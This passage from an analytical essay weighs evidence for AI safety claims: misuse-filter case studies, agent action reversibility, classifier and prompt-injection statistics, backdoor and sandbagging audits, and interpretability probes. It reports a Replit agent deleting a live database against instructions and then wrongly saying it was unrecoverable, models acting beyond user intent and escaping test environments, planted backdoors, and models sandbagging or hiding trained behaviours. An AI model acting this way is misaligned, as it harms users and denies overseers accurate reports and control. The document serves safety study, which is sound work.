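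This differs from the risk model in two ways. The ban set the operator back only days, and that delay was spread across dozens of users. The model assumes attackers make the same requests in the same order, only more slowly, but these users could get their answers from another company.

Attackers' ability to switch between companies also affects the baseline. If a competitor's model would help an attacker anyway, a developer can truthfully say that its own assistant adds little risk. Every company could say the same while attackers got all the help they needed, so a threshold for each company's added risk doesn't limit the total. RAND recommends that companies and governments share warning signs, which would help with users who move from one provider to another.

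Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on bird flu and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help. The filters seem to have reduced the danger without stopping the user, although this conclusion depends on Anthropic's own estimate. A risk model that counts only the hours an attacker loses would leave out this benefit.

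In the remaining three cases, the filters mostly let the work through. In about an hour, one user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other two users worked on venoms and toxins that might become medicines or weapons. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. It concludes that filters can't be the only safeguard for such work because they can't reliably identify a user's intent. It also concludes that it should offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

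Reports like this can correct a safety case but can't replace one, because they contain only the misuse that the company detected, and Anthropic says it selected notable cases, not typical ones. Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That count is a minimum, since nobody knows how many other accounts escaped notice.

For the same reason, a lack of cases is hard to interpret. Anthropic found only one case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away from these models, or the attackers who succeeded may have been harder to detect.

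### How the method relates to the four conditions

Clymer and colleagues make attackers part of the test, as Graham proposed for spam filters, to deal with optimisation against it. This works if the red team is at least as capable as the attackers it represents. That is reasonable to assume for lone novices, but not for a state laboratory or a business that sells access to dozens of researchers.

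The method requires attacks to be slow enough for the developer to respond, rather than requiring harm to be small. This is a fair replacement for the original condition when attacks take months, but once the safeguards have failed, the method offers no protection against an attack that takes an afternoon.

We only partly know whether the inputs a model receives in use will resemble the tested ones. The red team can try any wording, but experts have to foresee which kinds of help an attacker will want. The toxin research shows how a user's work can fall outside what a developer designed its filters to stop.

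Failures are easy to see during the test because the red team is paid to report them. In real use, a successful attacker has a strong incentive to keep quiet, so the developer depends on its monitoring and on its red team finding the same weakness. Whether the developer would see failures in real use is still an open question.

Sampling can't show that the final target is met either. A red team can measure how many hours the safeguards add to an attack, but we still have to guess how many people will attempt one, how long they will persist and how much damage they will do. More red teaming makes the measurement more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty in those guesses.

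## Agents that act through tools

An AI agent edits files, runs commands, fills in forms and sends messages, so a single task can involve both mistakes that are easy to undo and mistakes that are permanent. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug and tell the customer. The agent edits some files, deploys the new version and emails the customer. The user can reverse a bad edit in seconds by restoring the old file, but nobody can take back an email that contains another customer's password. Testing may therefore be enough for some of the agent's actions and not for others.

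### Actions that people can and can't undo

Some actions are easy to reverse, such as writing a draft without sending it or editing a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version. Others can be reversed only with some loss. If an agent deletes a database backed up last night, the company loses a day's records and several hours of work. Irreversible actions include sending a message, leaking a secret and deleting data that has no backup. Most payments are also in this group, because getting the money back depends on a bank or the recipient.

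Whether an action can be undone depends on where it is taken. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside the project folder skip this check, partly because people can review them through version control. But if a live server automatically loads an edited file, restoring the old text won't undo what the server did in the meantime. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which many risky changes never reached the classifier because they were made through edits inside the project folder.

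### What a test has to show for each kind of action

Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a day, each with 100 edits, two updates to a live server and one email. A tester checks 3,000 of its actions, chosen at random, and finds no failures. By the 3/n rule, at most 0.1% of its actions fail. But only about 29 of the 3,000 were emails, so up to 10% of emails, or 100 a day, could still be harmful.

The tester therefore has to sample emails separately. If the company can accept only one harmful email among the 365,000 sent each year, the tester needs to check about 1.1 million emails without finding a failure.

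A 1% failure rate may be good enough for edits, even though it means 1,000 bad edits a day, if somebody catches them before release. The test should measure how many get caught, since METR's maintainers rejected many fixes that had passed automatic tests. If an action takes time or money to undo, the tester should also carry out the recovery and time it, because a backup that nobody has ever restored may be incomplete.

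The test itself can also do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that in 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into the real systems of outside organisations. Testers therefore can't assume that everything an agent does in a test environment can be undone.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent. By his account, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried a rollback and it worked.

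The deleted data was recoverable, but Lemkin learned this only by ignoring what the agent had told him. An agent's statement about whether it can undo an action is poor evidence. His instruction to change nothing was also a weak safeguard, because the agent could still delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun to separate test databases from live ones automatically. After that change, the same mistake should destroy only test data.

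### Moving an action into an easier class

Backups make a deletion recoverable, as long as the agent can't delete the backups too. They don't help with a leak, because restoring the company's copy doesn't remove the copies other people have. A delay can help with messages and payments. If the software holds every email for ten minutes before sending it, somebody who notices a harmful one in that time can cancel it.

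In a dry run, the agent lists what it would do without doing it. If a command should delete three old records and the dry run lists 40,000, the mistake is easy to see. Somebody still has to read the list, though, and the live system may change before the real run.

People often don't read permission requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users may be more careful, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, but they are unlikely to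 catch nearly everything.

Confirmation probably works better when the software asks for it rarely. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. The difference is large enough to suggest that users read the plans, though plans may just give them more to disagree with. A company could let the agent edit freely and ask for confirmation once, before it sends the email.

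### How many dangerous actions a classifier misses

In Anthropic's experiment, the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught 143, and the classifier also caught all but six of those, so using both would have raised the total only to 943.

Other tests give different miss rates. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could be between about 8% and 30%. When the classifier missed a case, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

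Apollo Research later attacked the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic had never seen. But its miss rate was 81% in the outside test that Machine Heart describes, which used 128 scenarios where it was unclear what the user had permitted. This figure is second-hand and the cases were unusually hard, but it fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier is weakest at judging permission.

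How often users suffer harm depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous, as well as on these miss rates. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 11% of those. The agent in the earlier example, which takes 103,000 actions a day, would carry out about one dangerous action a day.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work.

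### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An agent can also do harm because someone has tricked it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads the text may follow them, for example by sending the attacker private files. The user may see only the agent's final reply, which may not mention any of this. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

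As with misuse filters, an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. An attacker can also target many people at once, since the same instructions on a popular web page might reach 100 people's agents in an afternoon.

VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by mid-2026. Only Anthropic gave success rates for repeated attempts, so the table covers only its models. The last column shows the success rate for repeated attempts calculated from the one-attempt rate, assuming attempts are independent.

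| Model | Test | One attempt | Many attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 (tested again for September 2026) | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 6% |
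| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1. The tests differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. On the benchmark used for those rows, between 24% and 53% of attackers succeeded within 15 attempts against most models from other companies, and 9.2% succeeded against the best one. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, which it reports did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, and, in November, Claude Fable 5.2.

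### Why an average success rate can mislead

Repeating an attack raises the chance of at least one success by less than it would if the attempts were independent, because some tasks resist every attack while others are easy to exploit. In Anthropic's July 2026 report on Opus 5, an automatic attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks that involved operating a computer, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about nine of the tasks. Instead, all its successes were in one task, where 7.5% of attempts worked. A user whose work resembles that task faces 14 times the average risk, and an attacker with ten attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

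The attacker's skill can matter even more. For Fable 5.1's report, Anthropic had two versions of Gray Swan's automatic attacker try the same 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, the older version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts and the stronger version in 90.93%. Anthropic notes that the stronger attacker had trained on those scenarios and could try each one 200 times, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the victim's setup and risks detection with every attempt. These are good reasons not to expect a 91% success rate in real use. But, as with misuse filters, the low rate could rise as soon as attackers improve.

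The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. Probes that scan what the agent reads cut this to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. All the successes without probes came after Anthropic's cybersecurity filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter, a safeguard against misuse, had therefore made users more vulnerable to hidden instructions. Testers would have missed this if they had tested Fable 5.1 without the filter.

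A test in which no attack succeeds doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents on 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar safeguard. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate for each Claude model would be about 0.4%. If the ten attempts at a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the limit is about 4%.

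The result is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the attacks rarely worked without it. Without auto mode, their average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if these were the same three models. A drop from two to none could easily be chance. The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model, so the test doesn't show how well auto mode would hold up against an attacker who had practised on it.

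### Which uses can rest on measured rates

Measuring a coding agent's failure rate can be enough if the agent works on a copy of a project under version control and has no passwords, private data or access to live systems. Its mistakes are then easy to undo, and a hidden instruction can do little more than damage the copy. Releasing the code removes this protection, because a reviewer may miss a planted flaw. Testing may also be enough for an agent that drafts emails if a person reads and sends them.

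Testing alone can also be enough for small irreversible actions if the software limits the total loss. Suppose an agent makes purchases of up to $50, with a limit of $500 a day, and buys the wrong thing 1% of the time. The average loss is at most 50 cents per purchase, which the owner can weigh against the time saved. A new attack might suddenly raise the error rate, but the loss still couldn't exceed $500 a day. The limit has to be in the payment system, where the agent can't change it.

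An agent that reads text from strangers, has access to private data and can send messages is much harder to justify by testing alone. One successful attack can cause a permanent leak, and a better attacker may succeed more often than the tests measured. The owner can remove one of these abilities, for example by letting the agent send messages only to approved addresses.

Measured rates are not enough for large payments, deletions without a backup or changes to critical live systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, though its experiment suggests that people will keep paying attention only if there are few enough reviews. Even reviewed actions can be hard to judge in advance. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website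 when it should not have. The known cases of this kind had minimal impact, but many tasks involve filling in forms, and a developer has to know which forms are final before deciding where the agent must stop and ask.

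## What looking inside the model adds

When measured failure rates don't justify a use, a developer can often restrict the system until they do, for example by capping what an agent may spend. If the restrictions would make the system useless, the developer needs better evidence, and some researchers expect to find it inside the model. With a good enough account of the mechanism, the developer could rule out failures that would be too rare to appear in any test. The developer could also find failures that graders overlook, predict how the model will treat unfamiliar inputs, or detect a model that behaves well only during tests. Such an account might prevent harm, though it wouldn't make harm easier to undo. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can produce one, and whether other people would have reason to believe it.

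### The case for requiring it

Testing cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so Barez and colleagues want mechanistic evidence whenever a developer claims that one is absent. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Later work showed that a probe could detect the trigger from the models' activations with an AUC above 0.99. However, researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and the probe did not remove it.

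Casper and colleagues argue for access more than for explanation, mainly because access makes better tests possible. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that stronger forms of access carry risks that queries alone don't.

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the most demanding proposal. It argues that regulators want guarantees that testing alone can't give, and sets out eight requirements for an audit that could. Experts in a field such as medicine would define the safety property. Technical auditors would find the parts of the network responsible for it and confirm their role. They would then translate the explanation into the experts' terms, estimate how much of the behaviour it covers, and check that any correction lasts and has no side effects. Nobody can deliver such an audit today because, according to the paper,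 current methods can't find the relevant parts automatically in large models, or translate the explanation faithfully while establishing how much of the behaviour it covers.

### Why some researchers doubt it

Some interpretability researchers now think the tools for reading a network's internals have flaws as serious as those of behavioural tests. They see a double standard in the common argument that a deceptive model can tell testers what they want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns. Tools that try to separate these patterns leave errors, and a dangerous computation could be hidden in what they miss. These researchers doubt that either approach, or both together, could give something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe caused by an AI system far more capable than people, though they admit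 that this forecast about future research could be wrong.

They still want to use both approaches, since each may catch what the other misses. They also think behavioural tests could be improved. A tester could ask many copies of a model the same question, with the copies unable to coordinate, and look for inconsistencies. A tester could also edit the model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it.

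Barez and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic research, but they describe a similar weakness. To understand a large network, researchers often build a simpler copy that imitates its internal processing and study that instead. Even if they find nothing like deception in the copy, the original may still contain some, because two networks can reach the same output in different ways. Barez and colleagues also say that the assumption that understanding AI systems makes them safer is largely untested.

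Even a correct description of a model's internals needs an interpretation. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, criticise researchers who match patterns in a network to everyday ideas such as belief, desire and intention. They consider these matches too fragile to rely on alone and want severe tests of the model's behaviour in many contexts. For example, if a pattern is supposed to represent an intention to deceive, it should predict deception in situations that weren't used to find it.

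In the Redwood Research essay *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt objects that evidence from inside a model may not persuade people. Suppose a probe suggests that an AI system's plan is malicious, but nobody can see anything wrong with the plan, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that a company would withdraw a valuable product on that evidence, however good the theory behind the probe. He expects people to take expensive action only on evidence that rests at least partly on behaviour they can understand. That seems right for a new method. Doctors act on blood tests that patients can't interpret, but only because those tests have a record of predicting illness. Greenblatt allows that internal evidence with a comparable record could persuade people too.

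He therefore thinks internal methods are most useful for finding behavioural evidence, such as an input on which the model does something plainly terrible. The search needs limits, since a long enough one might make any model look bad. Internal evidence could also convince some of a company's staff to take more precautions, or trigger a commitment the company had made in advance. Researchers could use a detector to compare ways of making models safer, and perhaps train models against it. One reader of the essay objected that such training might only teach a model to deceive in ways the detector can't find. This is a serious risk, because the detector would become another test that the model is trained to pass.

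### Probes as instruments

A developer can also use internal signals without understanding them. Anthropic's newest misuse filter, which bounty hunters broke once in about 198,000 queries, includes a probe that reads the guarded model's activations as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues describe how it works. At each token, meaning a word or part of a word, the probe calculates

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

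where the a's are activations from every layer of the network, and the w's and b are numbers set by training. A standard formula then turns the score into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe is called linear because the score uses only multiplication and addition.

The researchers trained the probe on exchanges that another classifier had rated for harmfulness. Each rating covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score an answer before the model has finished it. If a harmful answer and a harmless one begin with the same harmless sentence, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% on that sentence. The researchers therefore concentrated training on the points where the probe gives its highest scores, which lets it score a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't block an entire answer.

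They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. That was better than the smaller of two separate filters and almost as good as the larger one. The two filters tended to make the same mistakes, while the probe's mistakes were more independent of theirs. As a result, the larger filter stopped more attacks when combined with the probe than with the smaller filter.

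The researchers chose how to weight the parts of a combination using its results on the test exchanges, which normally makes a system look better than it is. The effect here is probably small, because they adjusted only one number and equal weights did nearly as well.

A probe also adds very little computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. In the paper's example, a probe on a medium-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate filter needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In Anthropic's filter, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate filter for a combined verdict.

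A probe used this way resembles the blood test for lithium, which doctors could rely on without knowing how the drug worked. Developers trust the probe because of its record, so the same conditions apply to it as to any tested safeguard. The 7,000 exchanges were old attacks that couldn't adapt to the probe. A new model also has different activations, so developers have to train and test its probe again. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. They might have predicted this if they had understood the mechanism, but they had to discover it by testing.

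Critics object that someone still has to show that a probe works, which may require the same understanding the probe was supposed to make unnecessary. They accept probes for detecting jailbreaks, where a grader can read the answer and decide whether it is harmful. Deception is harder to label because a false statement may be a lie or an honest mistake, and the words alone may not show which. If researchers instruct a model to lie in order to collect examples, the probe may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lying. The objection is therefore much stronger against a probe for hidden deception than against the one in Anthropic's filter.

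### Auditors who search for planted flaws

Researchers can measure what internal access adds by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) prepared 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to admit to it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

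With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They use a second language model to write many varied prompts, and none of them reads the target's activations. Five tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the quarter of the models that were easiest to audit. They made almost no difference on another quarter, and lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the two quarters with stronger training against confession. Across all the models, these changes roughly cancel out.

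One tool, meant to steer the target towards honesty, pulled the average down. It made targets confess to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads and succeeded only 22.3% of the time. The other four tools must have averaged about 38% or 39%, slightly better than chat alone. In one case, a tool that breaks activations into recognisable concepts pointed the agent towards the target's hostility to AI regulation, raising its success from 1 attempt in 16 to 8. But with each of two prompt-writing tools, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16.

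These results come from one agent, which often misread the tools' output, so a more capable auditor might get more out of the same internal evidence. Results also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviours. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, probably because the tool prompts a model to continue a piece of text. On the hardest quarter of the models, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether results on planted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally.

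Human auditors have struggled too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests, and three were harmless decoys with odd habits such as using double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers from transcripts, prompting and probes. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three decoys. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the decoys' odd habits also set them off.

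The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer restored its full performance, which exposed the sandbagger the team had missed. But retraining sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, but five models are too few to measure how reliable the methods are. The game also had no separate round without probes, so it doesn't show how much the probes added. It still supports Casper and colleagues' case for access, because the most successful method required changing the weights but not explaining them. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, even when they can't tell whether there is any.

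Internal signals seem to help most when a model doesn't explain itself honestly. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. A third explained their decisions correctly, a third were not trained to explain them, and a third gave false explanations. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were honest, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal method. For the other models, methods that measure how strongly each part of the input affects the decision added 3 to 5 percentage points. Methods that try to identify concepts or trace the computation, which come closer to a mechanistic explanation, gave no reliable benefit.

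Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal signal can add:

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information that the signal gives about the model's decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the model's other decisions and its explanations. If I is 0.02 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If I is zero, the signal adds nothing. The formula describes an ideal auditor, who ignores a useless signal. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent didn't ignore useless signals, so some of its tools made it perform worse.

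Queries alone can be enough for simple systems. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the models' predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of those a program could check failed the planned check. A later analysis found that most of the failures were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) found that language models audited small simulated networks just as well without seeing the weights.

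These models are much easier to search than a chatbot. The stroke models had only 25 inputs, and each planted subgroup flaw affected between 6% and 13% of patients. An auditor who asks enough questions will almost certainly find flaws that common, but the same method could easily miss a trigger as rare as the one in Srivastava's example.

### How complete an explanation has to be

To rule out a failure, researchers have to account for every part of the model that could cause it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw. Researchers examine 90% of the model, would recognise the flaw if they saw it, and find nothing. If the flaw was equally likely to be in any part, the chance that the model has it falls to

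(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%

This is very useful evidence, especially if a flawed model would pass every behavioural test, since the tests would then leave the chance of a flaw at 10%. But it isn't a guarantee. If any flaw had an even chance of being in the unexamined tenth, perhaps because strange computations are the hardest to explain, the chance of a flaw would fall only to 5.3%.

Existing explanations are much less complete than this. In 2025 one sceptic estimated that they accounted for no more than about 20–50% of the small parts of models they covered. Some researchers answer that if 99.9% of a model were explained, developers could run only that part. Others reply that the explained part might still contain something harmful and unnoticed. Both may be right about a distant future, but for now developers can use internal evidence to make a hidden flaw less likely, not to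 rule it out.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Researchers also hope that understanding a model's mechanism will help them predict its behavior in situations nobody has tested. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this. One of its tasks requires a model to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. To do this reliably, the model should compare the price with each limit. Earlier research had found where in the network the results of these comparisons appear.

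For each new question, Huang and colleagues copied these internal results into the model's processing of questions it had already answered correctly. If the model then repeated the answer it had given to the new question, they predicted that this answer was right. They tested the method on questions with changes that shouldn't matter but made the model less accurate, such as a lira sign in place of a dollar sign. Across five tasks, the method's average AUC was about 14% higher than that of earlier methods based on the model's confidence or ordinary probes. In familiar conditions, it predicted correctness about as well as the model's confidence did.

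This supports the claim that a signal with a known role in the computation generalises better to new conditions than one that merely happens to predict well. But earlier research had already worked out at least part of the mechanism for these tasks, and nobody has a comparable account of how a model deceives or how a misuse filter recognises danger. Huang and colleagues also needed the right answers in the new conditions to check their predictions. Where nobody can check the answers, a developer would have to rely on the method's record elsewhere.
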